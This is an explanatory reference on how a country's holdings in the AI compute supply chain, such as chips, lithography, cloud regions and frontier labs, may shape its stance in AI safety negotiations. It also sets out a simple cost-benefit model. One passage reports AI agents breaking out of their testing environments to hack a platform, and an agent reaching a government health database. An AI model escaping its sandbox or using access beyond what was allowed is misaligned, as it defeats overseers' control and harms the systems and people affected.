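# How a country's place in the compute supply chain shapes its stance in AI safety negotiations

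## The AI supply chain, the negotiating forums and the two explanations

The governments that negotiate over the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in international forums play very different roles in the industry that produces it. In September 2026 their positions were far apart. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models before release, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Their text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries the name of the prime minister of the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. It also carries the name of the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large data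 centres. Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The United States has more of the AI industry than any signatory, so it may have refused to sign because it had more to lose. Alternatively, the administration may rate the danger lower than the signatories do. To forecast the next refusal, an analyst needs to know which explanation to use, and that requires knowing which parts of the supply chain countries hold, where they negotiate, and what they are negotiating about.

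### From minerals to models

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. No country produces it alone. The compute supply chain starts with refined minerals and very pure materials. China produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each stage of the chain is and found that China holds its position because it built the refineries, not because the ores are rare elsewhere. Japan is an important supplier of the materials that come next, including silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals that coat them.

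A chip factory uses light to print circuit patterns onto those wafers, layer by layer. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. American and Japanese companies supply most of the other equipment, which deposits, etches and inspects the layers. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a factory lacking one type of machine cannot make up for it with more of another.

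US companies mainly design the world's AI chips, or accelerators, and also lead in the specialised software that engineers use to lay them out. NVIDIA is well ahead of its rivals in chips. It outsources fabrication, the manufacture of the chips, usually to the Taiwanese company TSMC for the most advanced processors. Less advanced fabrication takes place in more countries, but it is still concentrated. According to the OECD, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together have nearly 90% of the world's capacity.

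An accelerator also has to exchange data with its memory very quickly, so manufacturers stack several memory chips and place them beside the processor, an arrangement called high-bandwidth memory. Two of the three suppliers, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American. TSMC dominates the next step, packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then fit the finished units into servers. Some of this hardware work takes place near the customers, in countries such as Mexico, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

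The servers go into data centres, which need land, cooling and large amounts of electricity. Data centres accounted for 22% of Ireland's electricity demand in 2024. Cloud companies rent out the computing capacity, and the three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are American. Frontier labs, which develop AI models at or near the limit of current capability, are at the end of the chain. Many firms compete at this stage, but the number of countries is what matters in a negotiation between governments, and Akimitsu found that most of the firms are in just two, the United States and China.

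A country's holdings are the parts of this chain that lie on its territory or belong to its companies. A part can be in one country and belong to a company from another. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. If a rule slowed its work, people in Britain and the United States would lose different things.

Some stages are chokepoints, controlled by so few suppliers that those suppliers can deny others access. China put gallium and germanium under export licensing in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States the following year. A chip contains so little gallium that even a steep price rise hardly changes the chip's cost. The danger, in Akimitsu's analysis, is losing the supply altogether. Akimitsu draws on the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described how a state with legal authority over a central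 point in a global network can cut rivals off from it or use it to gather information about them.

This power has limits. The United States depends on Asian factories for most of its advanced chips, Taiwan's factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and ASML depends on specialist makers of optics and lasers. Marciniak calls this asymmetric interdependence. He adds that a chokepoint tends to weaken with use, because the targeted countries stockpile, find substitutes and build their own plants.

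*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors could track AI chips from the factory onwards, because fewer than 20 fabrication plants supply them. Any agreement with serious verification would therefore depend on the governments that host those plants. Those governments would carry much of the burden and might gain considerable influence.

### Where governments negotiate

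The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no charter or voting procedure, so it publishes a text only when every member accepts it. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the group began the Hiroshima AI process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

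The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has about forty member countries, most of them wealthy market economies. China is not a member. The OECD's council decides by mutual agreement, so a single member can block a text, or abstain and let the others proceed. The organisation can adopt decisions that bind its members, but its 2019 AI Principles are a non-binding recommendation.

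The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They have no fixed membership. The host government invites the others and steers the drafting, and each government then chooses whether to sign the non-binding result. The signatories therefore change from one summit to the next. China was among the 28 governments that, with the EU, backed the Bletchley declaration. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the 27 that signed the Seoul ministerial statement six months later, and China is not among them.

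The two United Nations bodies that matter are the General Assembly and the Security Council. All 193 member states have one vote each in the Assembly. Its resolutions are recommendations, and most need only a simple majority, though the Assembly often adopts them without a vote. The Security Council has 15 members and can bind every state, but it needs nine votes in favour and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Its meeting in September 2026 was a briefing and required no decision. The Assembly has gone further in building institutions. In 2025 it created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

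The decision rules affect what an outsider can learn from each forum. A G7 or OECD text shows what the most reluctant member would accept, but little about what the others wanted. Summit signatures and recorded UN votes reveal more, because outsiders can see which governments stayed away. Taiwan, which matters more to advanced fabrication than any other place, does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the UN, and it signed neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Seoul statement. These forums therefore offer no Taiwanese stance to compare with what its holdings might predict.

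### What the talks are about

Two dangers have been on the agenda from the beginning. At Bletchley, Computer Weekly reported, governments spoke of intentional misuse of AI and unintended problems of control. Misuse means somebody deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The governments at Seoul singled out the possibility that advanced models could help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. Loss of control means a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

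Incidents have since joined the list because some have now occurred. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Alongside misuse and loss of control, Bengio also named concentration of power as a major threat, which is partly a question of who holds which resources.

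Debates about AI's dangers usually also cover access and development. The leaders who called for control of frontier models also wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, warning the Security Council of "digital hegemony" and describing AI as "a shared asset for all humanity". Kratsios also offered access, but on American terms. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports his assurance that Washington wanted its "allies and partners" to share in the technology's benefits. The forum also affects which topics dominate. When the Security Council and the General Assembly both debated AI in September 2025, the General Assembly left military uses aside and concentrated on social, economic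 and scientific effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

A government's stance on AI safety therefore needs to be divided into three parts: how strict it wants the rules to be, who should set them, and who should get access to the technology. For example, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Russia's delegate told the UN Security Council that humans must keep control of AI, and then that states should settle the controls at national level. France's foreign minister used the same meeting to urge common rules and a global governance mechanism. The two countries differ on who should set the rules, though they would look close if Russia's stance were judged only by its endorsement of human control.

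### Holdings or beliefs

One explanation of these differences is that a government supports or resists a proposed rule according to its material stakes, meaning what its economy and its power would gain or lose from the rule. Mandatory testing could slow down a country's frontier labs and reduce their secrecy. A country that buys all its AI from abroad would lose little from such testing, and might get a say over products it already depends on.

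The other explanation is that governments act on what they believe about the danger. A government that thinks severe harm is likely will make sacrifices to prevent it, even ones that hurt its own companies, while one that thinks the fears are overblown will see no reason to. Here, risk belief means how likely and how serious a government *says* harm from advanced AI is, since outsiders cannot observe what ministers privately think. At the Security Council, for example, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the AI executives' warnings that "they are right" and promised to pursue a single set of global standards through the G20.

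The two explanations are hard to separate. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. He was speaking at the Pax Silica summit, where Washington was promoting partnerships among free-market economies. The remark may express a sincere judgement that the danger is modest, a wish to protect American companies, or both. A government with much to lose from regulation has a strong reason to play down the danger, while one with nothing at stake can express alarm without risking its own industry. If governments everywhere behaved this way, their stated beliefs would closely match their stances, even though their holdings in the supply chain were driving both.

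The United States and China both have large holdings, including most of the world's frontier labs between them, but they took opposite sides at the Council. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, remarks that President Trump's wish to leave AI as it is contrasts even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. This counts against any simple rule that countries with big AI industries resist global governance. It is weaker evidence against a more careful version of the rule, because China faces foreign restrictions on advanced chips and machines and could hope to loosen them through shared governance. But an explanation that can be adjusted after every surprise is not much use for forecasting, so researchers have to fix its predictions before they look at countries' positions.

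The two explanations can be compared by how well they predict a country's stance on a new proposal. One analyst guesses each country's stance knowing only what it holds in the supply chain, and another knowing only what its government has said about the risk. The better explanation yields fewer and smaller errors on cases that neither analyst used to work out the method. It should also beat simpler methods, such as assuming that a government will repeat its last position or follow Washington. The most useful cases are those where the two guesses differ, such as a country with large holdings whose leaders sound alarmed, or one with almost none whose leaders seem unconcerned. Changes over time also help separate the explanations, because a chip factory takes years to build. If a government reverses its stance within months, its holdings are unlikely to be the reason.

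If a country's holdings predict its stance better than its beliefs do, forecasters should watch factory construction, export licences and data-centre deals, most of which are known long in advance. If beliefs predict better, elections, ministers' speeches and the latest incident matter more, and a forecast can go out of date in a week. Negotiators also need to know which predicts better, because a guarantee of chip supplies might win over a government that is protecting its industry but would do little to persuade one that thinks the danger is imaginary. Evidence of what AI systems have actually done would have a better chance with that government.

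## Measuring what a country holds

Researchers need a consistent way to record a country's holdings before they can test whether those holdings predict its government's position. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) suggest three measurements in *AI Compute Sovereignty*: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of those that supply the chips. They call these levels of "compute sovereignty", a phrase governments use for having secure AI compute under their own authority. The three levels would miss ASML's chipmaking machines and Google DeepMind's researchers in London, so a full profile should also include the chokepoints a country's companies control and the frontier labs it hosts.

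### Compute on the country's territory

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map where developers can rent AI chips. The researchers listed the "cloud regions" of six leading public cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, as of October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres in one area, and customers choose which region will do their work. The researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to find out which chips each region offered. Of the 187 regions, in 39 countries, 101 offered at least one of the Nvidia chip models they were looking for. China had 27 of these regions, the United States 22, and the rest of the world 52.

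They then sorted countries by the newest chips in their public cloud regions. "Compute North" countries had at least one region with Nvidia's A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), which could train advanced models. Fifteen countries besides the United States and China qualified, and India was the only one outside the rich world. Thirteen "Compute South" countries offered nothing newer than the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running a finished model than to training one. Every other country was in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in these public clouds.

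These classes affect what a government could regulate. A Compute North government could require an audit before a developer trains a model in its data centres. But developers can usually send training work abroad without much loss of performance, so a country with strict rules might lose the business. Running a model from abroad is harder, because services such as voice assistants respond slowly when the server is far from the user. Compute South governments therefore have some say over which AI systems operate locally, but much less over which ones get built.

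The Oxford group repeated the census in 2025 and added three European companies, which brought its coverage to about 70% of the global cloud market. It found 225 cloud regions, and the 132 with AI accelerators were in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine could only run models. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the EU 27. South Africa was the only African country with any, and Brazil the only one in South America. The OECD has since adopted the method, and the chip list in its *AI compute* includes Google's and Amazon's own designs, which the 2023 census left out.

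The census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few accelerators scores the same as one with many thousands. Cloud companies keep the quantities secret. None of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would give a number, though they generally agreed that American regions had more of any given chip. The census also leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and most small cloud companies. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, looked at 19 specialised AI clouds in Europe alone. The 2023 census put Finland in the Compute Desert, although the country hosts LUMI, a public supercomputer with 11,912 AI-capable chips.

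Customs records give a better idea of quantity. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so the research group Epoch AI tracks them from there to the countries that import them, then adds an estimate of the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

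Customs records are least reliable for China, because smugglers don't declare their shipments honestly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds.

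### Who operates the data centres

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured how often foreign companies operate data centres outside the United States. They used an AI tool to search for projects in 193 countries, reviewed the results by hand, and by the third quarter of 2024 had a list of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese operators had 5% of all investment, and companies that the researchers could confirm as domestic had 11%.

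The 48% American share is a rough estimate. The researchers could not find an operator for 36% of the investment, and excluding that part raises the American share to about 75%. They used investment as a proxy for computing capacity, although building costs differ between countries. Their search prompt also asked about "sovereign compute projects", which probably favoured schemes that governments had publicised. Information on projects in China was scarce.

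Location and control differ because two governments can have legal authority over the same data center. The host country can regulate what happens on its territory, and the operator's home country can regulate its own companies even when they act abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American law enforcement obtain warrants for data that US companies hold anywhere. If the two governments disagree, the outcome depends on which can enforce its order and which the company obeys.

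Each government also controls different things. The host country can inspect the site or refuse it a grid connection. The operator's home government is better placed to demand customer records or make the company drop a customer. A country that designs the chips can withhold the next generation, but this has little effect on chips already installed. Kenya could face claims from several such governments at once, since it is one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators.

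They also estimated how far Washington's legal reach extends. They started with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%, for a total of about 76%. This may be too high, because the sample of 775 projects includes too little of China and so overstates the American share of the remaining 46%. By Epoch AI's count, China has more than a third of the AI compute outside the United States, but Chinese operators account for only 5% of the investment in the sample.

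The Oxford census shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies operate 87 AI hubs worldwide, more than three times the number on US soil. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have full sovereignty, in the sense of domestically owned data centres within their borders. American vendors now offer "sovereign" services to customers worried about relying on foreign infrastructure. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that these services can give a country more control over its infrastructure and data, but often change the form of its dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it.

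### Chips, chokepoints and labs

Nearly every country depends on American companies for its AI chips. Only the United States and China have accelerators from domestic suppliers, and American companies supply more than 95% of the accelerators in the Oxford data, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. China's main alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

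Chokepoints are spread across more countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan holds nearly all of that stage. The Netherlands holds all of extreme-ultraviolet lithography through ASML. *Nem EUA nem China* (Laranjeira, 2026) reports that one Japanese company supplies over 95% of a material that advanced chips need. High-bandwidth memory is harder to divide by country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of it the leading chip designers use, but not where it comes from. The nearest substitute is a count of suppliers, of which two are South Korean and one is American.

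An analyst also has to decide whether a chokepoint belongs to the country where the company is headquartered or the country where the factory is. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, record both for 47 countries and territories, using a list of 137 inputs and activities. Swiss companies supply nine of these, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves that the government has control.

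They also compared the list with 117 policy documents and found that a third of the items appeared in none of them. A government may therefore hold something valuable without treating it as an asset. That would make forecasts based on holdings less reliable, because a government cannot use an advantage in negotiations if it has not noticed it.

Frontier labs need their own entry because they are not always in the same country as the compute. The writer Dror Poleg charts the estimated computing power used to train notable AI models, and by August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. When a model's developers are in several countries, his chart divides credit for it equally among them, a choice that determines whether Britain gets any credit for the work of a company like Google DeepMind. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the top labs, according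 to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a country can have a lot of compute and no say over the most advanced models.

### Fourteen countries compared

The table uses the 2023 census for cloud regions. It names each country's home companies among the nine that the 2025 census covered, and leaves out chip suppliers because twelve of the fourteen countries depend on foreign designs. The column of other evidence draws on Epoch AI, Richardson and colleagues, and two other sources. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, now play only a marginal role in AI supercomputers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects and estimates where Europe's compute will be in 2031, assuming companies mostly build what they have announced.

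| Country | Cloud regions with AI chips, 2023 (class) | Home companies in the 2025 census | Other evidence on compute | Chokepoints and other strengths | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 (North) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | 72% of AI compute since 2022 | Chip design, design software, one of three memory suppliers | Most of the leaders |
| China | 27 (North) | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | About 10% of AI compute since 2022 | Gallium, germanium | Several |
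| Taiwan | 1 (South) | None | Over $10 billion of projects with no known US or Chinese operator | Almost all fabrication of leading AI chips; packaging | None |
| South Korea | 4 (North) | None | Over $10 billion of projects with no known US or Chinese operator | Two of three memory suppliers | None |
| Japan | 4 (North) | None | Marginal in AI supercomputers | Over 95% of one essential material; wafers; equipment | None |
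| Netherlands | 2 (North) | None | Site of over 500 megawatts by 2031 (forecast) | All extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | None |
| United Kingdom | 2 (North) | None | Marginal in AI supercomputers | None comparable | Google DeepMind (US-owned) |
| France | 1 (North) | OVHcloud | 37% of Europe's compute by 2031 (forecast) | None comparable | Mistral, behind the leaders |
| Germany | 2 (North) | Hetzner | Marginal in AI supercomputers | Optics and lasers for ASML | None |
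| Canada | 2 (North) | None | Announced sites of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts | None comparable | Cohere, behind the leaders |
| India | 3 (North) | None | Announced sites of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts | None comparable | None |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 (Desert) | None | 5-gigawatt campus planned | None | None |
| Singapore | 5 (North) | None | Most AI cloud regions after China and the US | Large exporter of AI hardware | None |
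| Kenya | 0 (Desert) | None | Both US and Chinese operators | None | None |

### The Netherlands: a chokepoint without a leading lab

The Netherlands had four cloud regions in the 2023 census, two of them with AI chips. One offered the H100, which was then available in no other country outside the United States. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that this reflects the country's role as an infrastructure hub for some big cloud companies. But expansion has been difficult. Richardson and colleagues found that Dutch data-centre projects had more setbacks than average and that environmental rules repeatedly delayed their planning.

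None of the nine cloud companies in the 2025 census is Dutch, so every cloud region it counted in the Netherlands has a foreign operator. The chips are also foreign, and no frontier lab has its headquarters in the country. On these measures, the Netherlands looks like a well-connected customer of the American industry.

ASML has its headquarters and main factory in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government has authority over both the company and the place where it assembles its machines. Ghori argues in *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* that this gives a country of 18 million people extraordinary power over the rivalry between the United States and China. The Dutch do have power, but they share it with Washington, which has a say over where the machines go because they contain American technology.

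Trade figures understate the Dutch position. The credit insurer Atradius ranks the Netherlands 11th among exporters of AI-related goods by value, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive, but this measure doesn't account for whether buyers could find another supplier.

### The United Arab Emirates: much compute, foreign chips

In October 2023 the UAE had three cloud regions but no AI chips in any of them, which put it in the Compute Desert with Kenya. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a May 2025 agreement between the UAE and the United States that included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Stanford AI Index put the world's total AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. One year's full allowance would be about 3% of that total if each chip were only as fast as an H100, and more if the chips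 were faster.

The UAE attracts data-centre builders because it can provide electricity quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranks the UAE and the United States as the top places to build a data centre. It calculates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, which matters more to a company than cheap power or tax breaks. The Atlantic Council adds that the Emirati state coordinates its AI plans closely and has plenty of its own capital to invest.

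The UAE controls no part of the chain that others need and cannot buy elsewhere. It designs none of the leading accelerators and makes neither the memory nor the machines needed to produce them. The chip agreement depends on continued American approval, so Washington could slow the campus by withholding deliveries. The UAE's location is also a risk. Epoch AI warned in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

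A Dutch threat to withhold ASML's machines would affect chipmakers everywhere. If the UAE withheld its electricity, developers would lose a good site but could look for another. The UAE's position could still improve faster, because a country can fill a data centre with imported chips within a few years, while nobody has managed to copy ASML.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

China's place depends heavily on what an analyst counts. It had the most AI cloud regions of any country in 2023. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Its share is smaller still when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China has only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres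 in operation or under construction, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

The United States is first or close to first on most measures, but the size of its lead varies. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites an Allianz Trade count that puts 45% of the world's data centres in the United States. The country also has 72% of recent AI compute. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, regardless of where it is located. In lithography, the United States trails the Netherlands and depends on it.

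The UAE's rank changes the most from one measure to another. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* used Epoch AI's data to rank countries by total AI supercomputer power, and it put the United States first with the equivalent of 39.7 million H100s. A chart of the same ranking on Voronoi shows the UAE second with more than 23 million and China far behind with 400,000. These cannot be totals for working machines, because the UAE's figure alone is larger than the Stanford estimate for the whole world. The ranking presumably includes planned sites at full size, and it captures little of what China has. An analyst who relied on it would treat the UAE as a computing superpower years before most of its chips arrived.

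Taiwan is an example of the opposite error. The 2023 census placed it in the Compute South, alongside Peru and Thailand, because it had a single cloud region with old chips. Yet its factories made almost every advanced chip in the Compute North.

Combining everything into one index does not solve the problem. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* assesses 12 countries and blocs on six parts of the supply chain, including energy, chips and models. It classes the Netherlands and the UAE together as "partially sovereign", which is fair as an average but hides that one has what the other lacks. It places Singapore, which had more AI cloud regions than either, among the countries that remain largely dependent. Any such index also needs weights, which an analyst has to set before looking at how governments voted.

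## Working out what material stakes predict

Knowing which part of the compute supply chain a country controls is not enough to predict what its government will want. A government whose companies make an indispensable machine might welcome international testing of AI models because inspectors would need its help, or resist it because it would have to share decisions it now makes alone. Political scientists have studied environmental treaties for more than thirty years to try to infer governments' positions from their material stakes. In those negotiations, too, governments weigh a shared danger against costs to their own industries.

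### Pushers, draggers and the countries in between

*The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) uses two variables to explain why some governments press for strict limits on pollution and others resist them. The first is ecological vulnerability, the damage a country suffers from the pollution. The second is abatement cost, the amount the country would spend on reducing it, as a share of national income.

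Countries with high vulnerability and low costs should be "pushers", which demand strict rules. Countries with low vulnerability and high costs should be "draggers", which oppose them. "Intermediates" are vulnerable but face high costs, while "bystanders" have low vulnerability and low costs. Both groups should take positions between those of the pushers and the draggers.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested this on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and on a European agreement to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30%. They later reported in *National Self-interest* (2002) that the ozone predictions had largely held. On sulphur, which causes acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected, and most of the other countries were passive.

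In some of the exceptions, a government changed its mind or was divided. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the sulphur agreement, but Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, overruled it. Britain's costs and exposure to acid rain were the same whichever of them prevailed.

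The typology did less well on climate change. *Explaining national climate change policies* (Rowlands 1995) used it to sort 24 OECD countries into three groups and predicted 11 of their positions correctly. Random guessing would have got about eight right. *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (Schuster 2018), an undergraduate thesis, found an exact match about a third of the time and a rough match about two thirds of the time. With four equally likely categories, chance would give an exact match a quarter of the time.

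The most detailed data come from *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations* (Bailer and Weiler, 2014). Bailer and Weiler coded more than 1,600 pages of proposed legal text that governments had submitted in the two years before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, and checked the results against interviews with delegates from 56 countries. They then measured how far each government stood from the median position on emission cuts by rich countries and on money to help poorer countries cut their own emissions.

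Governments with larger economies stood further from the median position on both money and emission cuts. Vulnerability to climate change brought countries closer to the median on money but made no significant difference on emission cuts. The share of a country's economy that came from oil, gas and coal had no significant effect on its distance from the median on either issue.

These results don't transfer directly to a question about strictness, because Bailer and Weiler counted distance from the median in both directions. An island state that wanted much deeper cuts than the median would look as uncooperative as an oil exporter that wanted much shallower ones. But their findings are a reason not to use the size of an industry as a stand-in for a government's stakes, and to predict a government's position on strictness separately from its position on who gets access to the technology.

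### What changes when the danger is AI

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta could gauge a country's vulnerability to ozone depletion by its skin cancer rates, and to acid rain by how much sulphur its soils and lakes could absorb. Nobody has a comparable figure for a country's vulnerability to misuse of AI or loss of control over it. A country with no frontier labs could still suffer if someone abroad used a model to make a biological weapon.

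If vulnerability is similar everywhere, it cannot explain why governments disagree. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warned that their classification becomes less robust when countries differ little on the two variables. For AI, the costs clearly differ between countries, and so do governments' beliefs about the danger. A model for AI should therefore replace measured vulnerability with each government's belief about the danger, and keep that belief separate from the costs.

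A rule can take power away from a government as well as money from its companies, and the environmental typology leaves out this loss of power.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where such power comes from. Companies build international networks for efficiency, and newcomers tend to connect to whichever hub already has the most connections. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, began in the 1970s as one of several competing systems. By 2016, about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries depended on it. A government with authority over a hub like this can use it against others, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

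Farrell and Newman use "panopticon effect" for collecting information from a hub and "chokepoint effect" for excluding others from it. To do either, a government needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The United States, for example, could make internet companies hand over data, but it had no domestic institutions for making them exclude other countries. When several governments share control of the hubs, they may have to act together.

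Control over parts of the compute supply chain can let a government monitor AI development and restrict access to chips. An international register of large training runs would give other governments some of the information that only Washington can now get from American cloud companies. An international body that decided who could buy advanced chips would take over a power that a few exporting governments now have. The governments that now control these parts of the supply chain would lose from both changes, and most others would gain.

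### A simple model

The following model is this reference's own. It is a device for making predictions explicit, and nobody has tested it against a large set of cases. A government supports a proposed rule if

**p × L × r + A > C + K**

where:

- p is the chance of grave harm from advanced AI, as the government believes it to be;
- L is the loss the country would suffer if the harm occurred;
- r is the share of the risk that the rule would remove;
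- A is what the country would gain in access to the technology or in voice over it;
- C is the cost of complying;
- K is the lead or leverage the country would give up.

The left side is the benefit of the rule and the right side is the loss it causes. L, A, C and K can be in any unit, as long as all four use the same one.

Suppose L is 1,000 and r is 0.2, so the rule would remove a fifth of the risk. All the numbers here are invented. The safety benefit is then 200 × p. A country with large holdings might have C + K = 10 and nothing to gain in access, so A = 0. It supports the rule if 200 × p exceeds 10, which happens when it puts the chance of grave harm above 5%. If its estimate rises from 4% to 6%, the benefit rises from 8 to 12 and the country switches from refusing the rule to agreeing to it.

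A country that holds very little of the supply chain has no lead to lose, and complying costs it almost nothing, so C + K = 1. The rule would also give it some say over products it already buys from abroad, so A = 2. Because A alone exceeds C + K, the country supports the rule at any p, even zero. Its ministers would vote the same way whether they thought the danger was imaginary or expected a catastrophe.

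Beliefs should therefore matter more among large holders than among small ones. Learning that a new government is alarmed about AI could reverse an analyst's forecast of a large holder's vote, but it would barely change the forecast for a small holder.

This has an upper limit. If C + K were 60, support would begin only at a risk of 30%. If no government put the risk above 20%, a country in that position would always refuse, and its beliefs would again make no difference. Beliefs matter most when the threshold for support falls within the range of governments' actual risk estimates.

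The general formula for that point is (C + K − A) ÷ (L × r). Suppose the large holder puts the risk at 3%. The safety benefit is then 6, which is 4 short of breaking even. The others could persuade it that the risk is above 5%, offer access or concessions worth more than 4, or find a cheaper way to test models that lowers C by more than 4. Environmental negotiators have used similar methods. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that governments accepted tighter ozone rules as the cost of abatement fell, and that countries with abatement technology to sell favoured stricter ones. A country with a strong business in testing AI models might also favour stricter rules.

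The value of r depends on who else takes part. If the countries with most of the frontier labs stayed out and r fell to 0.02, the large holder would need to put the risk above 50% before it agreed. A government may also hope to benefit from other countries' restraint without accepting limits itself, so r should include only the reduction that depends on its own support. For a country without labs, that reduction is close to zero, so its stance depends on A, C and K. The United States has less opportunity to free-ride, because a rule that exempted American labs would leave out most of the leading labs.

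C and K also depend on the text being negotiated. A government gives up little by signing a non-binding declaration, so its signature is weak evidence that it would accept mandatory testing. A refusal is more informative because it suggests that the government objects to the process itself or expects stricter rules to follow.

### Predictions for six roles

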